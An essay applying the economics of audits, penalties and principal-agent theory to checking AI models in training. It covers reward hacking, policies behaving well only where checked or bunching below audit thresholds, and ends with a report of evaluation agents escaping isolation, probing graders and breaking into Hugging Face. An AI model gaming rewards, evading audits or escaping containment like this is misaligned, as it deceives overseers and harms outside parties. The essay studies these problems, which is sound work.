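Raters can compare two answers quickly because they don't have to check whether either one is true. That check can take an expert an hour, so a trainer can do it for only some answers. An audit is a costly check of this kind, which reveals the true quality of the outputs selected for it. Economists have mainly studied audits of borrowers, taxpayers and insurance customers, who know something that the other party must pay to find out.

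### Why a loan has a fixed repayment

A company's bond pays the same whether the company does fairly well or extremely well, and an insurance policy with a deductible does not cover small losses. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, attributed both to the cost of checking. With a bond, only the company sees its result, and an investor must pay for an audit to learn it.

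Suppose an entrepreneur's project is equally likely to earn 20, 60, 100 or 140. A lender has financed it, and an audit costs her 8. Assume for now that the contract lists some of the possible reports, and that the lender always audits those and never audits the others.

The repayment must be the same for every result that the lender doesn't audit. If the entrepreneur owed 50 after a result of 100 and 70 after a result of 140, he would report 100 both times. He also can't owe more than this fixed amount after an audit, or he would report one of the unaudited results instead. And the lender has to audit every result too low to cover the fixed amount, because otherwise he could always report such a result and repay less.

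After an audit, the lender should take everything the project earned, because this allows a lower fixed repayment and so fewer audits. With a fixed repayment of 60, she audits only the result of 20 and takes all of it. She receives 50 on average and spends 2 on audits, which leaves her 48. If she let the entrepreneur keep 8 of the 20, she would need a fixed repayment above 60 to end up with 48 again, so she would have to audit the result of 60 as well. This would raise the average cost of audits to 4 and the fixed repayment to 68, and the entrepreneur would keep 28 on average instead of 30.

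This is an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy as the audit. In *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, Gale and Hellwig (1985) proved that such a loan is the best contract in a simple model of borrowing, and that the risk of a costly bankruptcy reduces investment. In Townsend's insurance version, the insurer investigates only losses above the deductible.

The lender audits reports of bad results because the entrepreneur gains by understating his result. In training, a policy gains by overstating its result, so the checks belong on claims of success. An admission of failure needs no check if it earns the lowest reward.

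### Checking at random

Townsend showed in the same paper that his all-or-nothing audits waste money. In his example, a borrower caught lying in an audit loses everything, so when audits are certain, lying is much worse than honesty. The lender can therefore audit somewhat less often, and honesty is still better for the borrower. Townsend called this a major criticism of the scheme he had just analyzed.

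To see how often checks are needed in training, suppose that an AI judge scores every output. It gives 1 point to a report that a program works and 0 to an admission that it doesn't. A person or a stronger checker then examines each report of success with probability $q$. A false report gains $G$ if nobody examines it and loses $F$ if the checker does. It doesn't pay on average if

$$(1-q)\,G-qF\le 0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\ge\frac{G}{G+F}.$$

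With $G=1$, deterring false reports requires a check rate of 10% if the penalty is 9, and 2% if the penalty is 49. If the checker recognizes only half of the false reports it examines, these rates double to 20% and 4%.

The expected training update depends on average scores, so the condition has the same form for a policy as for a person. But a taxpayer can respond to an announced audit rate before being audited, while a policy responds only to checks that actually happen. If a policy makes a false report in one answer in 1,000, a run of 300,000 answers contains 300 false reports, and checking 2% of answers catches about six.

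The condition also deters only reports that are certain to be false. A policy may not know whether its program works. If the report is true with probability $p$ and $G=1$, claiming success beats admitting failure when

$$p>1-\frac{1}{q(1+F)}.$$

At the minimum check rate, the right side is zero, so even a wild guess earns more than an admission. If the trainer keeps the penalty at 49 but checks 10% of reports instead of 2%, a claim earns more than an admission only when the claim is more than 80% likely to be true. She may want this for medical advice, but for routine programming it could lead the policy to give up on tasks it would usually complete.

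Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that, in very general circumstances, the principal should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true. Border and Sobel had found a similar result in *Samurai Accountant* (1987) for risk-neutral taxpayers who can't pay more than they have.

For example, suppose taxpayers have an income of 100 or 200, and the tax authority wants to collect 40 from the poorer and 100 from the richer. A richer taxpayer who reports 100 keeps 160 if he isn't audited and nothing if he is. An honest report leaves him 100, so the authority must audit 37.5% of low reports to make lying no more profitable on average. Now suppose the authority charges 57 on a low report and refunds it all if an audit confirms the report. If it audits 30% of low reports, poorer taxpayers still pay about 40 on average. A richer taxpayer who lies now keeps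 143 if he isn't audited, and about 100 on average, so auditing 30% is enough. The refund helps because only honest taxpayers can receive it.

A trainer could do the same by giving 0.8 points for an unchecked claim of success and 3.25 for one that passes a check. A true claim would still earn 1 point on average. With a penalty of 9 for a failed check, the necessary check rate would fall from 10% to 8.2%.

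### Rare checks with severe penalties

Many combinations of check rate and penalty deter equally well, so it seems natural to choose the one with the fewest checks. This idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to be better off for it, given the chance of conviction and the punishment. Catching offenders costs society money, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. McCubbin (2004), in *Optimal Tax Enforcement*, a review for the US Treasury, explains that this is why models in which the government chooses both the audit rate and the penalty usually recommend few audits and high penalties. If the penalty has no upper limit, the audit rate can be arbitrarily close to zero, much as in Mirrlees's scheme of rare but severe punishments.

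Becker noted that judges tend to believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, a risk-neutral offender responds equally to a 1% increase in either. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to severity and one who enjoys it responds more to certainty, so the judges can be right only if offenders enjoy risk.

The usual objection to large penalties with rare checks is that people can't pay more than they own. Border and Sobel rule out unlimited penalties for this reason. They also have to limit refunds, because otherwise the principal could replace almost all audits with tiny chances of enormous refunds. In training, the trainer is free to deduct 49 points, but a larger penalty makes the scores of false reports noisier. With $G=1$ and the smallest sufficient check rate, the variance of a false report's score is exactly $F$. If the penalty rises from 9 to 49, the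 trainer therefore needs more than five times as many false reports to estimate their average score equally well. Sampling noise thus limits how rare the checks can be, much as wealth does in the economic models.

Severe penalties also make mistakes worse. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the true reports it examines. With a 10% check rate and a penalty of 9, one true report in 200 loses 10 points. With a 2% rate and a penalty of 49, one in 1,000 loses 50 points. The average loss is 0.05 points in both cases, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent between the schemes, but a person who dislikes risk would strongly prefer the first. McCubbin points out that with heavy penalties, the authority must check more carefully and the accused fight harder. She cites a study by the economist James Andreoni in which heavier penalties made convictions so much rarer that the penalties had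 no net effect on crime.

If every offense carries the maximum penalty, offenders have no reason to choose a lesser one. A kidnapper who already faces the maximum faces no further penalty for killing the victim. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offense marginal deterrence, and trace the modern discussion of it to Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974), first published in 1970. The same problem arises if a trainer uses one penalty for all false reports. Suppose misreporting one feature of a program gains 1 point and misreporting the whole program gains 3. With a 10% check rate and a penalty of 9, the small lie earns nothing on average, but the big one earns 1.8. A penalty of 27 would remove the average gain from the big lie, but the trainer can impose it only if the small lie's penalty is below the maximum.

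### Why a checker might stop checking

If audits deter everyone, every audit finds an honest report. A tax authority that has received its returns would then save money by not auditing them. In Border and Sobel's model, it would also save the refunds. But taxpayers who expect this will lie. McCubbin concludes that a tax authority may be unable to commit credibly to the best audit policy. Debt contracts have the same weakness. According to the lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*, they keep monitoring costs low but are inefficient after the fact, since by then the audit only uses up money.

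Suppose an audit costs 2 and catching a false report is worth 20 to the auditor. An auditor who decides afresh each time will audit only if at least 10% of reports are false, so some lying must remain. A heavier penalty reduces the share of false reports only if the auditor receives it, because that share depends on the auditor's own costs and gains. Otherwise, fewer audits are enough to keep taxpayers from lying more, so the auditor audits less and the share stays at 10%.

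One remedy, from *Delegation as Commitment* (1989), is to give a manager authority over audits and a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. In that model, the manager achieves everything a binding promise would, but a government that kept the authority and committed itself to the same totals would not.

A trainer can solve this more easily by writing the check rate into the training code. A program draws a random number for each report and sends one in ten to the checker, whatever the earlier checks found. She may still be tempted to lower the rate between runs if expert reviews keep finding nothing. The policy doesn't need to notice or anticipate the change for it to have an effect. If false reports still appear occasionally, more of them will earn the full point, and training will make them more common again.

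### Choosing which reports to check

Checks are more effective if the trainer can choose which work to check. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who receives a cheap signal about the work and can pay for a second opinion. In its example, a customer buys code from an AI service and can't see whether the service used a strong or a weak model. Compiling the code costs almost nothing but reveals only a little, while a programmer's review costs more and reveals more. The customer decides in advance which signals will lead to a review and what she will pay in each case.

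In one of their cases, the cheap signal is uninformative. Good code is worth 2 to the customer and costs the service 1 to produce, bad code is worthless and free to produce, and a review costs the customer 1. If she always reviews, she pays 1 for the review and 1 for the code, and gains nothing. If she reviews with probability $p$ and pays $1/p$ only for code that passes, the service still receives 1 on average for good code, and she keeps $1-p$. Reviewing 10% of the code leaves her 0.9. Reviewing 2% leaves her 0.98, but she must pay 50 each time code passes.

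The principal can always do better by reviewing less often and offering a bigger payment, so no best contract exists. Garbuz and colleagues obtain one by assuming either that the principal cannot commit to a review rate or that she cannot pay more for reviewed work than for unreviewed work. Under the second restriction, the customer in this example would have to pay $1/p$ for unreviewed code too, so she would do best to review everything and would again gain nothing.

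They also show that finding the best signals to review is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The problem becomes manageable when the agent has only a few possible actions, such as a choice between three models. A policy can produce an enormous number of answers, so a trainer would first have to group them into a few kinds of behavior.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, considered many agents who claim different benefits, such as applicants to a US welfare program open only to people with less than $2,000 in assets. They count the payment a false claimant forfeits as part of the penalty, so the detection rate needed for deterrence is the payment divided by the penalty. Virginia, for example, charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus up to $100. With the full fee, deterring evasion of a $5 toll requires a detection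 rate of about 4.8% ($5 divided by $105).

Claims that earn more reward need to be checked more often. Suppose a policy earns 1 point for admitting that its program fails, 2 for claiming that it mostly works and 4 for claiming that it works completely. If a check catches a false claim, the policy loses the reward for that claim and 9 more points. To deter false claims, the check rate must be at least $1/11$, or about 9%, for claims that the program mostly works and $3/13$, or about 23%, for claims that it works completely.

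Das and colleagues assume that agents who are indifferent between honesty and lying do whatever is worse for the principal. She must therefore check slightly more than the condition requires, and in some cases she can get as close as she likes to the best result but not reach it. When full honesty would cost too much, the best policy in their model allows lying by the agents who have the least to gain from honesty. It also makes one kind of false claim slightly more attractive than the others, so all the lies are of that kind. A trainer might use this to steer false reports toward a claim that does little harm. They also found that adjusting the check rates to incoming reports does no better than fixing them in advance, if no single agent can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports.

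A trainer can also have the AI judge flag suspicious reports for human review. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, modeled a regulator that uses AI flags and human review to detect violations, and a firm that can redesign its conduct after each detection. Below a certain level of investment, better monitoring only gives reviewers more work, because the firm keeps redesigning. When review capacity is short, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

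An invented example shows why. A policy makes 100,000 reports of success, of which 1,000 are false, and people can review 1,000 of them.

| How the trainer chooses reports to review | Reports flagged | False reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 10 |
| Judge flags 90% of false and 5% of true reports | 5,850 | 154 |
| Judge flags 100% of false and 5% of true reports | 5,950 | 168 |
| Judge flags 90% of false and 1% of true reports | 1,890 | 476 |

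Perfect detection barely raises the number of false reports caught, while reducing false alarms triples it. But in the second and fourth rows, reviewers never see the 100 false reports that the judge misses. No penalty can deter these reports, and training will favor them, as it favored hidden bluffs in the earlier monitor example. So the trainer also needs to randomly check unflagged reports. In the second row, checking 2% of these would take 1,883 reviews, nearly twice the budget.

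She could instead make lying less attractive. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a principal who shares out a good and can audit only a fixed number of claimants. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with allocations that depart from her ideal ones to reduce the temptation to lie. If the trainer cut the reward for an unflagged claim from 1 point to 0.1 and kept the penalty at 49, the necessary check rate would fall to 0.2%, or about 190 reviews. However, true reports would also earn only a tenth of their former reward unless a reviewer confirmed them, so the policy would have much less incentive to write programs that work.

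## Do random checks work when models are trained?

The deterrence condition tells a trainer how often to check if the agent knows the odds of a check and weighs them. A policy in training never learns the odds, so experiments have to show whether occasional checks work. Checks also cost money, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a trainer who uses RLVR cannot replace them with a record of everything that happens, even though a program already scores every answer.

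### What the training record cannot show

In their model, a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Correct answers and hacks receive the same reward.

Suppose two answers to a prompt both pass the tests. In one case both are correct, and in the other the second fails on an input that the tests omit. The policy gets the same rewards in both cases, so it goes through the same updates, and every logged answer, probability and gradient has the same distribution. An alarm computed from these logs would therefore go off just as often when both answers are correct as when the second is wrong.

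Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help much, because the record would look the same whether the first answer or the second was the hack. Any method of labeling an accepted answer from the record is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. Making the second answer rarer likewise helps in one case and does harm in the other, so no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct answers. This limit applies to the KL penalty, which uses only the policy and its reward.

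The proof allows for every pattern of right and wrong answers that agrees with the verifier, but a trainer usually knows more about which answers are right. If a program just lists the expected test outputs, she can tell that it is a hack by reading it. She is then using knowledge about correctness that the verifier didn't supply, as the theorem requires.

Moya and colleagues also worked out when hacks take over. If the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, hacks' share of accepted answers grows only if it is already above half. Real models share parameters between answers, and an update that teaches the policy to get answers accepted can favor hacks over correct ones. In a simulation with shared parameters, correctness rose along with the reward when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers. When they began as 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

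### Using audits to correct the updates

The obvious way to use audits is to push down the probability of the hacks they find, but with shared parameters the push can also make correct answers rarer. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would change the acceptance rate. If $g$ is the gradient of the probability of acceptance and $h$ the gradient of the probability of the audited hacks, the parameters move in the direction

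$$g-\lambda\Big(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{|g|^2}\,g\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The bracket is perpendicular to $g$, so acceptance rises as fast as it would without audits. Since every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

Suppose a policy gives a correct answer 30% of the time, a hack 30% and a rejected answer 40%, and has a separate parameter for each. Without audits, the probabilities of the correct answer and the hack each rise at a rate of 0.043. The correction lowers the hack's parameter, raises the correct answer's by the same amount and does not change the rejected answer's. With $\lambda=2$, the hack's probability falls at a rate of 0.047 and the correct answer's rises at 0.133. If $\lambda$ is below about 0.96, hacks still become more common.

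The theorem assumes that the audits cover every hack the policy produces and the updates follow exact gradients. Moya and colleagues argue that partial coverage can be enough if suppressing the audited hacks also suppresses the rest, and tested this on a language model with half a billion parameters.

The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every replacement was right, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending, so a model that copied the hint would pass. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then trained it for 20 rounds with GRPO. On new prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction and an audit of every accepted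 answer, 97.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers instead, 95.2% were correct.

The result is impressive, but the conditions were favorable. The audits were always right, and the prompts encouraged a single, very common kind of hack. At the start, auditing a quarter of accepted answers would find seven or eight hacks in every 100 answers. If the policy had produced the hack only once in 1,000 answers, the same audits would have found one hack in every 4,000 answers.

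### Frequent mild fines against rare severe ones

Moya and colleagues used audits to determine which way to change the policy. Wang and colleagues instead used them to impose fines, as in the economic theory of deterrence, and tested whether rare audits with large fines work differently from frequent audits with small fines when the expected fine is the same.

They trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model, as before. Unaudited answers received the reward model's score. Audited answers received the score from the two stronger models that stood in for true quality, minus a fine $F$ for each unit of rent above a tolerance. They set the tolerance so that 10% of the starting policy's answers exceeded it. The expected fine per unit of excess rent, which is the audit probability times $F$, was always 1, a value they chose in short trial runs. In those runs, an expected fine of 1 closed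 44% of the gap in rent between training without audits and training on the stronger models' scores, while expected fines of 0.1 and 0.3 closed only 17% and 20%.

The Gemma judges then compared each trained policy's answers with the starting policy's. The table also gives the capture index, which is the share of the gain in score not matched by a gain in true quality.

| Scheme | Answers audited | Fine per unit of rent | Trained policy preferred | Capture index |
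|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Quality score, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Quality score for every answer | 100% | – | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Each tenfold increase in the audit probability raised the judges' preference by 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare severe audits did little better than no audits. They halved the capture index, but mainly by holding down the reward model's score, since true quality ended almost the same as without audits. The researchers relied on the judges rather than the index because audits feed the quality score into training. Most of the judges' gain came between 2% and 5%, and the three runs at 5% differed a good deal, so the 3.9-point figure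 describes the trend only roughly.

By Becker's argument, the three fines should deter equally. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) likewise derives that when people can fake the qualifications that an automated decision rewards, the chance of detection and the penalty affect their behavior only through the product of the two.

A policy changes only when training samples an answer and scores it, not in response to an announced fine. The expected fine is an average over far more answers than the 512 in each step of these runs. At a 2% audit rate, about ten answers per step were audited, and at the start of training about one of those would have exceeded the tolerance. At a 20% rate, about ten audited answers would have exceeded it. For an answer one unit above the tolerance, the variance of the fine is 49 at the 2% rate, 19 at 5% and 4 at 20%.

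One heavily fined answer can therefore dominate an update, which then penalizes everything about that answer, including its subject and phrasing, not just the fault. The bracket in the update rule fell as low as −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. If noise is the main reason severe fines did worse, they should do better with many more answers per step, because the noise would average out. Attitude to risk plays no part here, unlike in Becker's model. Frequent fines probably worked better because they gave the policy a clearer signal.

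Auditing more answers could also improve the policy without fines, because more of the reward then comes from the quality score. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran a "back tax" condition, in which 5% of answers received the quality score but no fine. This gained 1.4 points over no audits, while auditing 5% with fines gained 4.3, so they attribute most of the effect to deterrence. That seems right at 5%. But at 20% the quality score enters the reward four times as often, and without a matching control we can't tell how much of the gain came from fines.

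### Random or targeted audits

The targeted scheme audited an answer whenever the Qwen reward model's score exceeded the Llama reward model's by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers chose the threshold to audit 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. With a random scheme, the trainer knows in advance what share of answers will be audited.

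Random checks at the 5% rate raised the judges' preference by 0.28 points per thousand audits and targeted checks raised it by 0.26, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the two are equally efficient. I think this understates the benefit of targeting, because audits have diminishing returns and the targeted scheme audited 8.2% of answers. It gained more than random audits did at 20%. However, it beat random audits at 5% by only 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3, so the experiment doesn't show which is better.

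The policy can also learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Economists look for this in tax data, where incomes sometimes bunch just below the level at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the disagreement between the reward models. Under targeted audits, they found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% under random audits, which have no threshold. This is weak evidence of avoidance, since the interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero. The policy didn't escape the audits on a large scale, as the share of audited answers rose during training.

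### When the agent can tell that a check is coming

In 2026, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden studied when random oversight deters AI agents that can conceal their actions. According to *Blindfold* (2026), they found that random checks deter a utility-maximizing agent only if it can't learn of the checks before it acts.

In the earlier example, a 10% check rate and a penalty of 9 points were enough to remove the average gain from a false report worth 1 point. If the agent knows when a check is coming, it tells the truth when it will be checked and lies the other 90% of the time, for an average gain of 0.9 points. A larger penalty makes no difference, because the agent never receives it.

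A trained policy can learn to behave better only where it is checked, without reasoning about checks. If a trainer audits only medical questions, the penalties make the policy more honest about medicine but may not change its other answers. The trainer can avoid this by having a program randomly decide whether to audit after the policy has finished its answer, because nothing in the prompt is then related to the decision. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the random audits were chosen this way but the targeted ones were not.

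A developer can also announce checks in a finished model's prompt, which is closer to Becker's setting. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested whether AI agents would cheat on coding tasks. Among the models registered for the main test, a stated threat of review deterred one, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them.

### When the auditor is also being trained

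So far the audit rate or rule has been fixed in the training code. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one model, the solver, alongside a second, the auditor, which decided what to audit.

The solver gains $\Omega$ from misbehaving, for example by giving a persuasive wrong answer, and loses $D$ if the auditor checks that answer. It does best to behave if the auditor checks with a probability above $\Omega/D$. The auditor earns $r_c$ for catching a bad answer, loses $r_f$ for accusing a good one, and pays $r_a$ for each audit. With $0<\Omega<D$ and audits that are costly but worth making against a bad answer, neither can settle on a fixed action. In the only equilibrium, the solver behaves with probability

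$$\frac{r_c-r_a}{r_c+r_f}$$

and the auditor checks with probability $\Omega/D$.

The solver's penalty $D$ doesn't appear in the first expression, just as a heavier penalty didn't reduce lying when the tax authority couldn't commit to audits. With $r_c=1$, $r_f=0.5$, $r_a=0.1$, $\Omega=1$ and $D=10$, the solver behaves 60% of the time and the auditor checks 10% of answers. If the trainer raises the penalty to 50, the auditor checks 2% of answers and the solver still behaves 60% of the time. If she instead raises the auditor's reward for a catch from 1 to 5, the solver behaves 89% of the time.

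Two learning models may not reach this equilibrium either. If the solver becomes honest, the auditor learns to stop checking. The solver then learns to misbehave, and the auditor must learn to check again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose changing the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight sets of rewards, trains both models with it for a while, tests them on other problems, and uses the results to choose the next set.

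They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model as both solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor either wrote a test meant to break the program or let it pass. Before training, 62% of the solver's responses were wrong programs. Training with the controller reduced this share to 29%, but it stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or when the solver was trained alone.

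On 400 tasks from another benchmark, the solver still gave fewer wrong programs than one trained with a fixed reward for correctness (57% against 84%). But it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer tasks. It also scored below the untrained model on the researchers' own measure of value, which counts a correct program as 1, declining as 0.1 and an undetected error as −1.

Each condition had a single run, so some of the difference could be chance. The experiment also provides little evidence about occasional checks, because the researchers ran every program against reference tests and based the rewards on the results. It supports adapting rewards when two models learn together and the trainer can already tell correct programs from incorrect ones.

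### How many checks find a rare error

When the trainer can't easily tell whether an answer is wrong, she is limited by how many answers experts can check. If a share $\varepsilon$ of answers is wrong, $n$ random checks miss every error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, so she needs about $3/\varepsilon$ checks to find at least one error with 95% probability. Estimating the error rate takes many more checks. The last column gives the number needed for an estimate that is usually within a fifth of the true rate.

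| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks to find one error (95% chance) | Checks to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 860 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 960,000 |

If each check takes an hour, an expert would need about a year and a half of full-time work to find one error of the third kind. Even after 300 checks without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1%.

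Jason Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, found a similar limit for calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the number of checks times the error rate is below roughly 1, no method can detect miscalibration. Wang concludes that "better models are harder to audit" because their errors are rarer. The paper is about calibration, but simple counting leads to the same conclusion for faults in general.

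Fines also have little effect on rare errors in training. With 300,000 answers and a 2% audit rate, the trainer makes 6,000 checks. Those checks would find a fault that appears once in 10,000 answers 0.6 times on average, and in more than half of such runs they would not find it at all. In those runs the model would never be fined for the fault, so the size of the fine would not matter.

Trainers can make fewer checks by targeting them, if they have a signal that points to likely errors. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, studied a system that attaches a confidence score to each decision. Their method audits every decision below a threshold and spot-checks the others with a small probability $\gamma$. Each error found moves the threshold, and an error found by a spot check counts for more because it represents many that nobody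 checked.

The method keeps the share of errors that escape audit close to a target, such as 10%, even if the confidence scores are poor or the system changes in response to earlier audits. The gap from the target is at most $(1/\eta+1/\gamma)/N$, where $\eta$ is the size of the threshold's adjustments and $N$ is the expected number of errors. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, the gap is at most 1.5 percentage points if 2,000 of 20,000 decisions are wrong. If only 20 are wrong, the bound is 150 points, so it guarantees nothing. Gibbs and colleagues suggest a different measure of error for such cases.

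A trainer can also look for prompts on which errors are more common. If a fault appears in 1% of answers to some kind of prompt and 0.1% overall, she needs a tenth as many checks to find it there, but the rate she measures will apply only to those prompts.

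## Where does the analogy between trained models and hired agents fail?

Paul Christiano had warned that delegating to AI could end in catastrophe. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson replied that people who hire agents usually end up better off, despite some shirking and the occasional lie. He argued that if a trained model is like a hired agent, the benefits of its work should also outweigh the harm from its faults, however capable it becomes.

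### Would the losses stay modest?

Christiano had described two ways this could happen. AI systems might become very good at raising whatever people can measure while everything else slowly gets worse. Training might also produce systems that try to expand their own influence until they can cause a sudden breakdown. Hanson treated both as predictions about agency costs, which he argued usually grow in proportion to the work done. Suppose a job yields 100, of which 10 is lost through poor incentives and the agent keeps 20 as rent, leaving the principal 70. If another agent yields 200 and agency costs grow in proportion, the principal gets 140. For people to end up worse off than before, agency costs would have to grow much faster than output, and Hanson saw no support for this in the economic literature. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers would do worse on average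 by choosing more capable ones.

His conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions of the standard model. The principal predicts what the agent will do under each contract and can always hire nobody, so on average she does at least as well as she would without an agent.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his scenario required unusually large rents. He said it didn't, because ordinary rents would make AI systems richer, and people would then share the world with a powerful competitor. Suppose AI raises yearly output from 100 to 1,000 and the systems keep 60% of it. People then have 400, which is four times as much as before but less than the systems' 600. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict.

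Christiano feared harm that would come later, from what the systems did with their wealth. Agency theory measures the size of an agent's rent but not how she uses it. As Carlier and Davidson point out, if an agent buys a gun with her earnings and shoots the principal, the shooting is not an agency rent. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano added that people might be unable to reverse the decision to delegate. He compared it to delegating all work to 100 billion employees, who together would be far more powerful than their employers and would mostly not want to go back.

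Hanson can be right about rents without refuting Christiano. But Christiano's argument assumes that AI systems hold resources of their own, and a policy in training owns nothing. The argument applies better to future systems that trade or control computing power, which Carlier and Davidson suggest as a substitute for the wage.

For such systems, the size of the rent matters, and it depends on how hard the work is to monitor. In the earlier bonus example, an idle agent succeeded 40% of the time and the rent was 10. If an idle agent could collect the bonus 70% of the time by making failures look like successes, the bonus would have to be 100 and the rent would be 70. Competition can reduce rents by letting the principal pick the agent with the smallest incentive problem. That helps less when the competitors are copies of one model, because they share the same incentive problem.

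### A principal weaker than her agent

Carlier and Davidson searched at length and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson replied that models with a limited principal and a fully rational agent do exist and don't show huge extra rents. That is some evidence for his view, but a few models can't settle the question because results in this field depend heavily on each model's assumptions.

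Most agency models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected that courts and police may not be able to restrain very capable AI. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would promptly notice if they couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems and would stop using the systems, but this assumes that people find out in time.

### Actions the principal never considered

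The incentive constraint covers every action open to the agent, but a real principal can check only the actions she has thought of. Economists call it unawareness when she doesn't know about an action.

The agent in the earlier example earns a bonus of 25 for success. Working costs it 10 and succeeds 80% of the time, so it expects to gain 10. If a shortcut costs 2, succeeds 95% of the time and does damage of 500 elsewhere, the agent expects $0.95\times25-2=21.75$ from the shortcut and takes it. Success is worth 100 to the principal, so she expects $95-23.75-500$, a loss of about 429. The damage doesn't enter the agent's payoff, so the agent would take the shortcut however large the damage was.

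The principal's option to hire nobody no longer protects her, because she doesn't know she should use it. Carroll's robust contracts allow for unknown actions, but the worst possible output in his model is zero, so the agent can't cause damage like this.

The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson a similar example. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, and capturing the gas is the only method she has considered. If a chemical reaction would also remove it but indirectly kill everyone, her reward may encourage the agent to use that reaction. Garrett suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so obvious. The absence of catastrophes from the literature is therefore weak evidence that they won't happen.

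We would probably learn little from new models of unawareness, because the open question is whether designers will overlook a harmful action, and a modeler has to assume the answer. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has said that simple terms in the objective can easily prevent harmful actions. We could not learn from an agency model whether his terms covered every such action.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

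In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service, and about 700 of them then took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated at OpenAI's offices and concluded, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained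 those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it.

OpenAI had not set up such a check. In the standard model, both sides know the contract, but these agents responded to terms they had wrongly inferred. OpenAI had not planned for agents that would attack another company to learn about a test.

OpenAI was only partly unaware, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs. In May, staff saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation run, which they allowed to continue. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service, made repairs, and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI detected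 suspicious activity on July 19. This counts against Carlier and Davidson's assumption that people would promptly notice a loss of control and stop.

Some of what happened fits agency theory well, because the trainer's measure rewarded cheating and training produced more of it. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that models had earned reward for going out of bounds. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden program, copied the answer and received full credit, which reinforced the behavior. Probing of this kind became more common over part of one training run.

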